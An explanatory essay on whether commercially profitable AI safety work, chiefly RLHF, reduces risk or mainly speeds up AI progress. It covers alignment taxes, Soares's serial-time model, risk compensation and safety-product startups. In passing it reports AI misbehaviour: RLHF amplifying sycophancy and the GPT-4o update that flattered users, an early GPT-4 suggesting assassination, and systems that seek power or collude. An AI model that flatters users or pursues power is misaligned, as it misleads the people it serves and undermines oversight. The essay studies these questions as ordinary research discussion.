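# Does commercially valuable AI safety work make AI safer, or only faster?

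## What an alignment windfall is, and why it is disputed

An alignment windfall is a piece of AI safety work that also earns money for the company that does it. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work. The usual worry is that a careful developer ends up with a system that is slower to build, more expensive to run or worse at its job than a careless developer's. But some safety techniques have made products better, and companies have adopted them for that reason. People who fear catastrophe from advanced AI disagree about whether to welcome this. A technique that makes AI both better behaved and more profitable might make the future safer, or it might mainly attract more investment in building systems that nobody knows how to control.

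The standard example of an alignment windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first trained on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next, which is a different skill from doing what someone asks. When OpenAI researchers asked their model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts instead of a story. After RLHF, a model of the same size wrote the story.

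The method starts with people writing examples of good answers, which the language model learns to imitate. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score new answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model does the scoring, people don't have to read every answer.

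*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI's alignment team built, called InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors as judges. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only what was in the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' uses, money spent on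 aligning existing models achieved more than money spent on bigger ones.

Both sides of the dispute can cite that conclusion, one as evidence that alignment work is commercially worthwhile, and the other as evidence that a safety team had found a better way to improve the product than making the model a hundred times larger.

### Taxes and windfalls

An *alignment tax* is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In 2024, James Brady of Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, introduced the *alignment windfall* as its counterpart. He defines both as investments that a company expects to help align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society). Such an investment is a tax if its net effect on the company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months is negative, and a windfall if it is positive.

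Brady's most concrete example of a tax is adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Training for it often takes more data and more complicated code, and the resulting model can do worse on ordinary inputs. He also counts avoiding power-seeking as a tax, since a system that gathers resources and colludes with other systems may be worth more to its owner in the short run.

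Brady counts RLHF, interpretability tools and factored cognition as windfalls. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and its tools help engineers find faults in a model. A company that sells such tools has a reason to make them accurate. Factored cognition means splitting a hard task into small subtasks that people can inspect separately, which is how Elicit's product works. Brady regards Elicit as the best existing example of a windfall, and he may be right, but he has a business interest in the answer.

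For RLHF he points to an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. Nathan Labenz, one of the volunteers who tested it, found it completely amoral. At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. No company could comfortably sell such a model, and OpenAI used RLHF to train the behaviour out before the public release. Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, put the full cost of RLHF, including staff and engineering, at 5 to 20% of the total for that model. That is much more than the computing figures suggest, but still modest for something customers would pay for.

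Whether a given technique counts as a tax depends on how it is measured. Ouyang and colleagues reported a tax for InstructGPT: after RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered much of the loss, but not all, by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. By Brady's measure these losses matter little, because OpenAI's customers were not paying for performance on these tests. His definition also has a time limit, so a safety measure that pays for itself after five years is a tax, even though a company might still be wise to invest in it.

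### What the company expects

One half of Brady's definition is easier to check than the other. A company can see from its accounts after a year whether an investment was profitable, but it can only expect that the investment will help to align transformative AI. The definition requires only that expectation, so an investment can qualify as a windfall and turn out not to help alignment at all.

RLHF shows how this could happen, because it trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. The result is sycophancy: the model endorses what the user believes even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the training makes this worse. In an idealised form, RLHF turns the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into a new one:

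$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Any trait that is more common among high-scoring answers therefore becomes more common in the trained model, whether or not anyone wanted it. Under gentle training, the model becomes more sycophantic on a prompt that contains a mistake if answers that agree with the mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it.

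To find out how often that is so, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess at the answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the pool of answers grew, choosing the highest-scoring one produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. The percentage may not carry over to the private reward models that large companies use, since the study used public models and answers written to order. Even if it does, selecting for high scores favoured correct answers on most prompts.

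OpenAI met the problem in a live product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in a pre-launch trial seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

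OpenAI introduced the update as a product improvement, not as alignment work, so this is not a clean case of a failed windfall. But it does show that the same training methods can raise user satisfaction while making the model less aligned, and that the commercial test did not catch the difference. OpenAI recovered quickly because millions of people could see the fault. A fault that users could not see would have given less warning, and people who worry about transformative AI are most concerned about faults of that kind.

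### Speed, direction and adoption

One piece of safety work can change how fast AI advances, which kind of AI companies build, and how widely they adopt a safety measure. Arguments about windfalls often go wrong by treating a gain on one of these as a gain on all three, which doesn't seem to be true of RLHF.

RLHF made models more useful at little cost, and it spread from a research project into commercial products. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report 2026, still includes it among training practices but warns that human judgments vary and contain errors. (Ouyang and colleagues' judges agreed with one another about 73% of the time.) For anyone who wanted companies to train their models on human judgments of behaviour, adoption has gone about as well as it could. Adversarial robustness lacks that commercial pull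 because customers rarely ask for it.

RLHF almost certainly sped up AI progress, because better products bring in money. Paul Christiano, who led some of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, defends it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) against the charge that it did more harm than good. He agrees that it sped up progress but thinks the effect was small. Some commenters on his essay think the effect was large, and credit RLHF with much of the success of ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

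The effect on the kind of AI is the hardest to judge. RLHF changes how a very large network behaves, but people still mostly do not understand how the network works. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 and, when asked to be respectful, less toxic. It was also more obedient in general, so when asked to be toxic it was far more toxic than GPT-3. A deeper disagreement is whether RLHF is more dangerous than training models only to imitate human text. One commenter on Christiano's essay prefers imitation, arguing that it keeps a model's behaviour close to what people actually write and that RLHF removes this safeguard. Christiano suspects that RLHF is no more dangerous than imitation at the same level of usefulness, though he says he is unsure. He also values RLHF as a first step, since several more ambitious alignment proposals need the same machinery for learning from human judgments.

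So even if two readers agree on every fact above, the one who cares mostly about adoption will probably call RLHF a success, and the one who cares mostly about speed will consider it harmful.

The idea that the order of inventions matters, as well as their pace, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered an advance that helps attack and defence equally to be generally neutral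 for security.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, add *substitute* technologies to those worth advancing. A substitute does the same job as a risky technology with less risk, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. They also say that in practice the policy requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and be able to change its timing, and they find that both are only sometimes possible.

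Under this principle, a windfall should advance protection more than it advances the danger, or replace a dangerous way of building AI with a less dangerous one. This is a stricter standard than "it helps with safety and it sells". The principle doesn't require AI as a whole to go slower. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other threats such as nanotechnology.

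The objection to windfalls is that useful safety work mostly makes AI more capable and more profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to align them. The commercial defence is that companies under competitive pressure will skip safety measures that cost them money, so only profitable measures will be in use when they are needed. The safer-by-design defence is that some ways of building capable AI are less dangerous than the likely alternative, for reasons that can be given in advance, and that a company that makes those ways profitable changes what everyone else builds. How much weight each argument deserves depends a great deal on whether one thinks AI progress should be slowed and whether it can be.

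## The objection: useful safety work brings dangerous AI sooner

Nate Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that a safety technique that also makes AI more capable is usually a bad trade, even if it does more for alignment than for capability. Many researchers would call it a good one. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on aligning very powerful AI, thinks alignment research needs calendar time, and a technique that brings dangerous AI closer leaves less of it. Researchers who model competition between AI developers have a separate worry, that companies may respond to a technique that makes AI safer by building something more powerful, until the risk is back where it started or even higher.

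### Research that more people cannot hurry

In Soares's toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces. Different people can work on these four at the same time, but extra people can't speed any of them up. The long pieces need *serial time*, calendar time that has to pass because each step builds on the one before.

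If AGI is 26 years away and work on the long pieces starts today, that work takes 25 years and finishes a year before AGI arrives. Now suppose a project immediately completes all 900 of the parallel person-years, which is nine-tenths of the work, but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives in 24 years, a year before the long pieces are finished. In the model, it is fatal for AGI to arrive before the alignment work is done.

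If AGI is 40 years away, the same project is worth doing. It leaves 38 years, which is 13 more than the long pieces need, and it saves 900 person-years of labour. But every such project uses up some of the same 15 spare years. Seven of them would bring AGI to 26 years away, and an eighth would bring it to 24, one year too few for the long pieces. If each of the eight teams considered only its own effect, all eight would decide to go ahead.

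If AGI is only 20 years away, the long pieces wouldn't be finished in time anyway, so losing two years changes nothing. In this model, the loss matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now should expect the loss to cut the chance of finishing in time by 5 percentage points. That is a very large loss when human survival is at stake, but 900 person-years of research might justify it if they raise the chance of success by more than that. The model does refute the idea that a good ratio of alignment to capability is enough, but it doesn't show that every loss of time is fatal. One commenter on Soares's note reasonably asked him to quantify how much the lost time matters compared with everything else that safety work affects.

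Soares's evidence that alignment needs a lot of serial time comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks that fields often build themselves around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation, trained on those concepts but young enough to rethink them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it. He puts theories of how minds work at the serial end and observing how existing models behave at the parallel end, since thousands of people can do the latter at once. He places much of today's alignment work somewhere in between. RLHF and other commercial successes look closer to the parallel end, which is why his argument matters so much for windfalls.

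Another commenter objected that all of Soares's examples are theoretical, and that engineering goes much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. One reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. That will convince people who expect to need a full theory of alignment, but probably not those who expect a practical craft to be enough. They think researchers could align each generation of AI just well enough for it to help align the next.

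Soares's argument also assumes that capability research, unlike alignment research, has little serial work left. If building AGI also required long stretches of serial work, a safety technique that sped up only the parallel part of capability research would barely change when AGI arrives. A commenter who raised this guessed that Soares expects the remaining capability work to be mostly scaling up and adjusting what already exists. Someone who thinks AGI still needs a few deep ideas should worry less about a technique that makes today's chatbots better.

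### Whether someone else would have done it

Safety researchers often defend their work by saying that any capability gain would have come soon anyway. Paul Christiano says this about RLHF, and *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, is partly a reply to him. Conjecture thinks he overestimates how quickly people find and use good ideas. Few researchers worked at the frontier, and before ChatGPT they felt little pressure from the market. A small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for a few years before the idea became widely known. Labs then trained their models to do it, and the models became much more capable.

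Conjecture adds that even a short head start can matter because progress compounds. It illustrates this with a graph of exponential growth, in which a small early boost to AI capabilities brings the first lethal AGI significantly closer.

Under exponential growth alone, a discovery brings every later level of capability forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every $D$ years and the discovery raises it by a fraction $f$, that amount is $D \log_2(1+f)$ years. With a doubling every year, a 10% boost brings the danger point forward by about seven weeks, whether it was three years away or thirty. This is true even though the gap in capability between the boosted path and the original one keeps growing.

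The dates move apart only if the discovery makes growth itself faster. If it cuts the doubling time from twelve months to eleven, and the danger point is ten doublings away, the danger arrives ten months sooner. The more doublings remain, the more time is lost. A windfall could have this effect because making money attracts investors. So Conjecture may be right to worry about windfalls in particular, though for a different reason from the one in its graph. People have tried to estimate whether RLHF sped up growth in this way, and they disagree.

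The defence also reduces the good a safety team can claim, along with the harm. If a company would have found a profitable technique six months later anyway, the team that found it first can count only six months of the safety benefit, just as it counts only six months of the speed-up. The exception would be a team that changed something lasting, such as which of two competing techniques the industry adopted.

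More generally, Conjecture places the burden of proof on those who would advance AI capabilities. It tells people who think unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe to treat advancing capabilities as they would treat stealing, which is perhaps necessary in an extreme case but not justified by a merely plausible argument. People can gain money and prestige by finding such arguments, and one group can act on them without anyone else's consent. If every alignment researcher decides that their own contribution to capabilities is negligible, the contributions still add up, as they do with the eight projects above. This seems right as a warning about bias, but it doesn't show how much any given technique sped up AI progress. Christiano also argues that holding progress back leads to a bigger jump later. This reply matters most to people deciding whether to slow AI down.

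### Waiting for better models to study

Some alignment research may be impossible until more advanced models exist. A commenter on Soares's note gives an example from interpretability. Researchers can't make sense of the patterns that a small network learns to detect when it is trained to read handwritten digits. They can make sense of most of the patterns in a much larger network trained on a wide range of photographs, so someone who had insisted on understanding the small network first would have wasted their time.

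AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a bolder version among the reasons people give for not slowing down, which is to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work when it is most useful. Soares answers it with an imaginary conversation between himself and an unusually conscientious capability researcher, who promises to pause at that point. Soares doubts that the pause would last, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, the field publishes its important ideas and has bad computer security, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to carry on. The researcher replies that, even so, the best minds in the world will by then be working on alignment, with plenty of money behind them. Soares says that this would produce many person-years in very few calendar years, which is little help if somebody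 has to go away for a handful of years to rethink the basic concepts, and the field may need more than one such rethink.

That answer works if the serial research can begin today. But if one of the 25-year pieces can't start until a model of a certain ability exists, a technique that brings both that model and AGI forward by two years doesn't shorten the time available for it, because its start and its deadline move together. The gap that matters is then between models good enough to learn from and models that are dangerous. One commenter took almost this view, and guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Someone else replied that this time is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of.

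Soares doesn't oppose all alignment research that might speed up AI. He is much more positive about *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what it is for a system to have goals and make decisions. He sees this work as more serial than most alignment research, meaning that more of its steps have to be done in order. If it went well enough to advance capabilities, he would expect it to have also solved a real part of the alignment problem. The people doing it rarely publish results that beat the best existing systems, and most AI engineers aren't paying attention to it. But he adds that unusual research, if it speeds up AI at all, is more likely to speed it up a lot, so these researchers should also be careful about what they publish.

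Theory may be more worrying than he thinks. Companies already have good reasons to fix the everyday faults of their products, so outside research on those faults mostly replaces work that would have happened anyway. They have less reason to pay for deep theory that their rivals could use for free. If a theoretical advance were the missing step that made nearly general AI reliable enough to sell, but left its most dangerous faults in place, others might not have found it for years.

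In a later appeal, *Request*, Soares asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake, but exempted alignment researchers who do it reluctantly, as a side effect. The exemption is fair in principle but very easy to claim, since almost anyone at a safety-minded company could describe their job that way. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, are stricter. They suggest that safety researchers should try not to speed up general capabilities at all, a standard that little commercially valuable safety work would meet.

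### Safety that companies spend on performance

A safety technique could leave the date of AGI unchanged and still fail to make anyone safer. The usual advice, for example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is to make safe designs perform better, so that developers give up less when they choose safety. But a developer can use that improvement either to reduce the risk from the system it was already planning or to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk.

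Economists call the second response *risk compensation*. In the classic study, published in 1975, Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled most of the benefit. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies the idea to AI, reports especially strong evidence for a large effect in NASCAR racing, but says many studies elsewhere have found little or none. It suggests RLHF as a possible AI example, because making models more reliable may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

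Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this for competing AI companies in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, illustrates their result with a hypothetical case. Safety researchers find a way to align many but not all AI systems with little loss of performance, and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems companies deploy are exactly as risky as before. In the model this can happen because each company uses the discovery to build a more powerful system than it would otherwise have dared to, hoping to beat its rivals.

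The result depends on how much companies were already holding back. A company that ignores safety already builds the most powerful system it can, so a safety discovery only makes that system safer. A company that cares somewhat about safety has been holding back, so it can respond to the discovery by building a more powerful system. Small safety improvements are therefore most dependable when companies are reckless, while only large ones are sure to help when companies are moderately careful. Total risk can even be higher than without the discovery, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the competition between companies takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

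### When more safety means more risk

A much simpler model, with one developer and no rivals, shows why the answer varies so much. It is only an illustration, and it leaves out most of what Trager and colleagues include. The developer chooses how powerful to make its system. Call this performance $p$, measured by what it is worth to the developer, and let $s$ be the safety of the technology. The probability of an accident is $p^2/(2s)$, so it rises with performance and falls with safety. An accident costs the developer $L$. The developer therefore chooses $p$ to make this as large as possible:

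$$p - L\,\frac{p^2}{2s}$$

An extra unit of performance earns the developer 1 and adds $Lp/s$ to the expected loss from accidents. The developer raises performance until the two are equal, at $p = s/L$. Substituting this into the formula for accidents gives a risk of $s/(2L^2)$, so doubling the safety of the technology doubles the risk.

If $L = 10$ and $s = 4$, the developer chooses a performance of 0.4 and accepts a 2% risk. If researchers then double $s$ to 8, the same system's risk falls to 1%. But the developer responds by doubling performance to 0.8, which quadruples the risk to 4%.

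The developer is better off, because it chose freely. Whether society is better off depends on how much accidents harm other people. If an accident does additional harm $E$ to others, the total value to everyone is $s(L-E)/(2L^2)$. More safety raises this total only if $E < L$, meaning that the developer loses more from its own accidents than everyone else combined. (This assumes that the developer captures the whole benefit. If the public gains as much again from the system's performance, the condition becomes $E < 3L$.) Ordinary product faults might meet that condition. A catastrophe that kills most of humanity would not, because the company can lose only its own business and its own people.

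These results depend on the benefit growing in proportion to performance. Suppose instead that each doubling of performance is worth the same amount as the last, so that the developer gains $\ln p$ instead of $p$. It then chooses $p = \sqrt{s/L}$, and the risk is $1/(2L)$ whatever the value of $s$. The developer uses the whole safety gain to raise performance, so society gets a better product at the same risk. If something such as hardware limits or a law caps performance, further safety improvements reduce risk once the developer reaches the cap. The table gives the accident risk in each case for $L = 10$. The last column uses the original benefit, with performance capped at 0.8.

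| Safety $s$ | Performance stays at 0.4 | Benefit proportional to performance | Logarithmic benefit | Performance capped at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 8 | 1% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 32 | 0.25% | 16% | 5% | 1% |

With the cap, safety research raises the risk before lowering it. Researchers have to make the technology four times as safe to return to the original 2% risk. Raising $L$, for instance by making the developer legally liable for more of the harm, lowers the risk much faster as long as the cap isn't binding. In the proportional case, doubling $L$ then cuts the risk to a quarter.

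*Notes on risk compensation* has its own one-developer model, for catastrophes that the developer wouldn't survive either. The lab's payoff is $(C+k)\,e^{-C/S}$, where $C$ is capability, $S$ is the amount of safety work done by outsiders, $e^{-C/S}$ is the probability of survival, and $k$ is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab chooses $C = S - k$ if that is above zero. If $k$ is positive, as it presumably is for most people, the lab doesn't build the dangerous system when $S$ is below $k$, and everyone survives. As $S$ rises above $k$, the chance of survival falls, to 82% at $1.25k$ and 61% at $2k$.

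Early aviation followed a similar pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Later safety work did make each flight much safer, partly because there was little performance left to gain by taking more risk. Even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money on the ticket.

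The essay suggests looking for safety work that mainly helps the moderately capable systems companies were going to release anyway, because a technique that makes the most powerful systems much safer encourages companies to release them. The essay presents this as one consideration among several, and there are obvious reasons to want the most powerful systems to be safe. But for a windfall, it suggests asking which product the technique makes possible, as well as how much safer it makes the current one.

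### How well the models fit

The most serious doubt about this objection is whether AI companies hold back for safety reasons at all. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thought they weren't doing so to any meaningful degree, and might never. If so, they are already developing AI as fast as they can, and safety research reduces the risk without speeding them up. The essay largely accepted this for the AI systems of its time but expected it to change as systems became more dangerous. Once a company delays or cancels a powerful model because it isn't safe enough, a safety improvement could lead to the model's release. The same commenter pointed out that much safety research also shows people how large the risks are, which makes an unusually optimistic company less likely to press ahead alone.

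Release may also be all-or-nothing, with a company releasing a system only once it estimates that the risk of catastrophe is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the company has built a system with a 3% risk and left it switched off. Safety researchers reduce the risk to 0.9%, so the company releases the system, and the risk to the public rises from zero to 0.9%. Even that could be far too high for society, since the company doesn't bear most of the loss.

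How bad this is depends on whether small failures and catastrophic ones have the same causes. A household robot that occasionally injured a child would not sell. If its fault is a mild form of one that would make a much more powerful machine lethal, fixing it reduces both dangers. If the two faults are unrelated, fixing the first creates a profitable market for robots and does nothing about the lethal one, which may not appear until the machines are much more capable. Safety research is most harmful in this second case, especially when alignment is very hard and the people in charge don't know it.

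Competition can strengthen or weaken this objection. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each additional competitor leads companies to spend a larger share of their resources on speed. They may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. A model with only one developer leaves out this effect. But intense rivalry can also leave less room for risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce overall risk when the rivals are more hostile, because hostile rivals are already inclined to use the riskiest versions of a technology.

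Capability research can also benefit safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that if a reasonable developer in a hurry gets less and less value from extra usefulness, capability research increases how much the developer is willing to give up for safety. No single model can show which of these effects is largest. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, who built another model of AI races, warn in *Information in risky technology races* against relying too much on any one model, including theirs. The simplified version above needs at least as much caution, since changing one assumption turned a doubling of risk into no change.

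A more recent argument against safety research assumes that the research slows companies down. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (p doom is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) argues that, because unregulated companies can ignore new safety measures, only cautious ones will adopt them, and they will fall behind while reckless ones build the most powerful systems. According to the essay, its weakest premise may be that higher safety standards slow a company down. That premise is mostly false for windfalls, because a measure that pays for itself within a year doesn't hold back the company that adopts it and gives reckless rivals a reason to copy it.

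## The case that safety should pay

A company doesn't have to care about safety to copy a safety technique that makes money. The commercial defence of windfalls rests on this, and James Brady argues for it from the way startups behave. Perhaps 90% of startups fail, and only about 1.5% do well. Together they search on a huge scale for ways to make money, often in areas where law and public opinion are still unsettled. The prize for leading in AI may be so large that companies can't tolerate much that slows them down. Under that pressure, they eventually cut safety measures that cost money, because these look like waste, and keep those that earn it.

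Brady grants that some of the leading AI labs seem careful. He worries more about the companies that come after them, which may care less or even reject safety delays on principle.

But laws and reputation can change which safety work is profitable. Suppose a safety check costs a company $10 million a year and prevents $7 million in lost sales, so the company will drop it. If a new law adds $4 million in expected fines for companies without the check, keeping it becomes cheaper. A good reputation can have the same effect. Volvo spent decades advertising its crumple zones and airbags, and Brady hopes that AI companies will one day compete on safety like that. He thinks the public doesn't yet know enough about AI risk for this to work. For now, companies mostly try to avoid embarrassments such as the factual error in Alphabet's launch adverts, which briefly wiped $100 billion off its value.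 Safety-minded companies may also find it easier to hire good people.

Companies can only pursue opportunities they know about, and Brady thinks they know of few. Startups rarely look more than a month or two ahead, and one that found a windfall would have good reason to keep it secret. Academics would publish one, but many lack the data and computing power to find it. Brady therefore wants people to look for windfalls and advertise them, and he hopes others will copy Elicit out of self-interest.

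Most of this seems right as a description of companies, but the market rewards only the part of a technique that customers notice. In the GPT-4o episode, that part was flattery. Brady doesn't claim that the market is enough by itself, and he supports regulation as one of several layers of defence.

### A technique nobody can afford to skip

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, took the argument further in 2024 with *The case for a negative alignment tax*. The tax is negative when a system's safety properties make it more capable. Companies that skip safety work would then fall behind, whereas with a tax of zero they would merely have no reason to skip it. In the essay's best case, a technique would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

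AE Studio admits that nothing like this exists yet. Its main example is RLHF, which all the major labs use, including some that, in its view, hardly seem to care about alignment. It also mentions process supervision (rewarding each step of a model's reasoning) and its own favourite, "prosocial" AI, whose goals would include the goals of others.

One commenter objected that an agent will always be worse at pursuing its own goal if it also has to serve someone else's. That is true, but a customer cares about the customer's goal, and an agent that also pursues a different goal will be worse at serving it. However, an agent that serves its customer perfectly can still be dangerous to everyone else.

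In 2025, AE Studio compared alignment to clean energy. Solar power cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. In 2015 the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, switched to renewable electricity because it was cheaper and its price was more stable. AE Studio thinks alignment could also become the economical choice, and wants governments to fund neglected research to bring its cost down.

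Public support and decades of research made solar power cheap, which is a good argument for spending money on safety measures that aren't profitable yet. The comparison is weaker once those measures become profitable, because solar power is a substitute for coal, whereas a technique that makes an existing kind of AI more pleasant to use doesn't replace anything.

### Selling safety as a product

In 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued for companies that sell safety products. *The case for AGI safety products* defines these as products that meaningfully increase the safety of AGI and also make a profit. By AGI he means systems able to run research projects that would take an expert six months or longer. His candidates include tools that test models for dangerous behaviour, attack them to find faults, or monitor AI agents as they work. Apollo is building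 monitors for AI agents that write code.

If AI takes over much of the economy, the people overseeing it will need such tools. Hobbhahn notes that IT security is already about 5 to 10% of the size of the IT market. He also expects AI systems to do more and more safety research, and the computing for this could cost $10–100 million in 2026 or 2027. Investors can probably provide that much money faster than charities can. But he doesn't expect purely profit-seeking companies to do safety work well, because somebody has to anticipate catastrophic risks before any customer has experienced them.

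Hobbhahn's argument depends on what he calls transfer. Techniques that work on today's systems must also work on much more powerful ones. He expects this because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of current AI. The problems that customers pay to solve must also be similar enough to the ones that matter for AGI. Access controls, for example, can stop a malicious employee today and a misaligned AI later. Hobbhahn accepts that his argument shouldn't convince someone who thinks alignment mainly needs new theory. Nate Soares, who describes pieces of serial work that take 25 years, presumably holds that view.

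Even where transfer works, a company that starts by selling safety tests to AI labs may shift to capability tests and training environments if it finds that the labs pay more for them. It can always justify the shift, for example by arguing that a bigger company can afford more safety work. Hobbhahn says he worries about this kind of motivated reasoning in himself.

One reader of his essay was considering building safety monitors and asked whether they would just make AI reliable enough to sell, since people might use AI less without them. Apollo replied that good monitors probably do make commercial AI more useful, but are unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at the labs already work on full-time. The reader pointed out that more useful applications also make it more profitable to develop the underlying models. The reader's point about speed seems to me better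 than Apollo's, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. A monitor that catches an agent doing something dangerous might well be worth having even if it leads to slightly more investment in AI.

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, concede that markets are terrible at pricing safety. They still favour companies, partly because revenue shows whether anybody wants the product and a company can sell a safety measure to people who would never read a research paper about it. They also argue, as Brady does not, that governments can require a safety measure once companies can buy it. They also use Volvo to answer the problem of secrecy. Volvo gave away the patent for its three-point seat belt, and by one estimate the belt has saved a million lives.

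One commenter on their essay objected that AI's failures do a lot to slow its development, so fixing them is dangerous. The reply was that money and national security drive the race, which would continue despite the failures. Another complained that safety companies almost always drift into making things worse. The reply was that Anthropic, which started with a safety mission and now speeds up the frontier, is the strongest example, but that there are too few cases to establish a pattern. Mawby, Brady and Hobbhahn are all building safety companies, so most of the people making the commercial case have a stake in it.

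### What alignment researchers think

AE Studio's interest in negative taxes grew out of a survey. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 people. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then rated what they thought the alignment community believed.

About 70% of respondents disagreed somewhat or strongly with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." About 65% disagreed that "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." Respondents had expected the community to lean toward seeing the two kinds of work as incompatible.

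A commenter on AE Studio's essay objected that both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap. Somebody very worried about capability gains could reject both, so the percentages don't show that most researchers welcome such gains. The objection matters less for the gap between the actual and predicted answers, because respondents saw the same wording both times. Many of them apparently overestimated their colleagues' hostility to capability gains.

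The respondents also may not all have been grant-funded alignment researchers, as the essay calls them. In the comments on its *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take part. Nearly all the respondents came through a post on the forum LessWrong.

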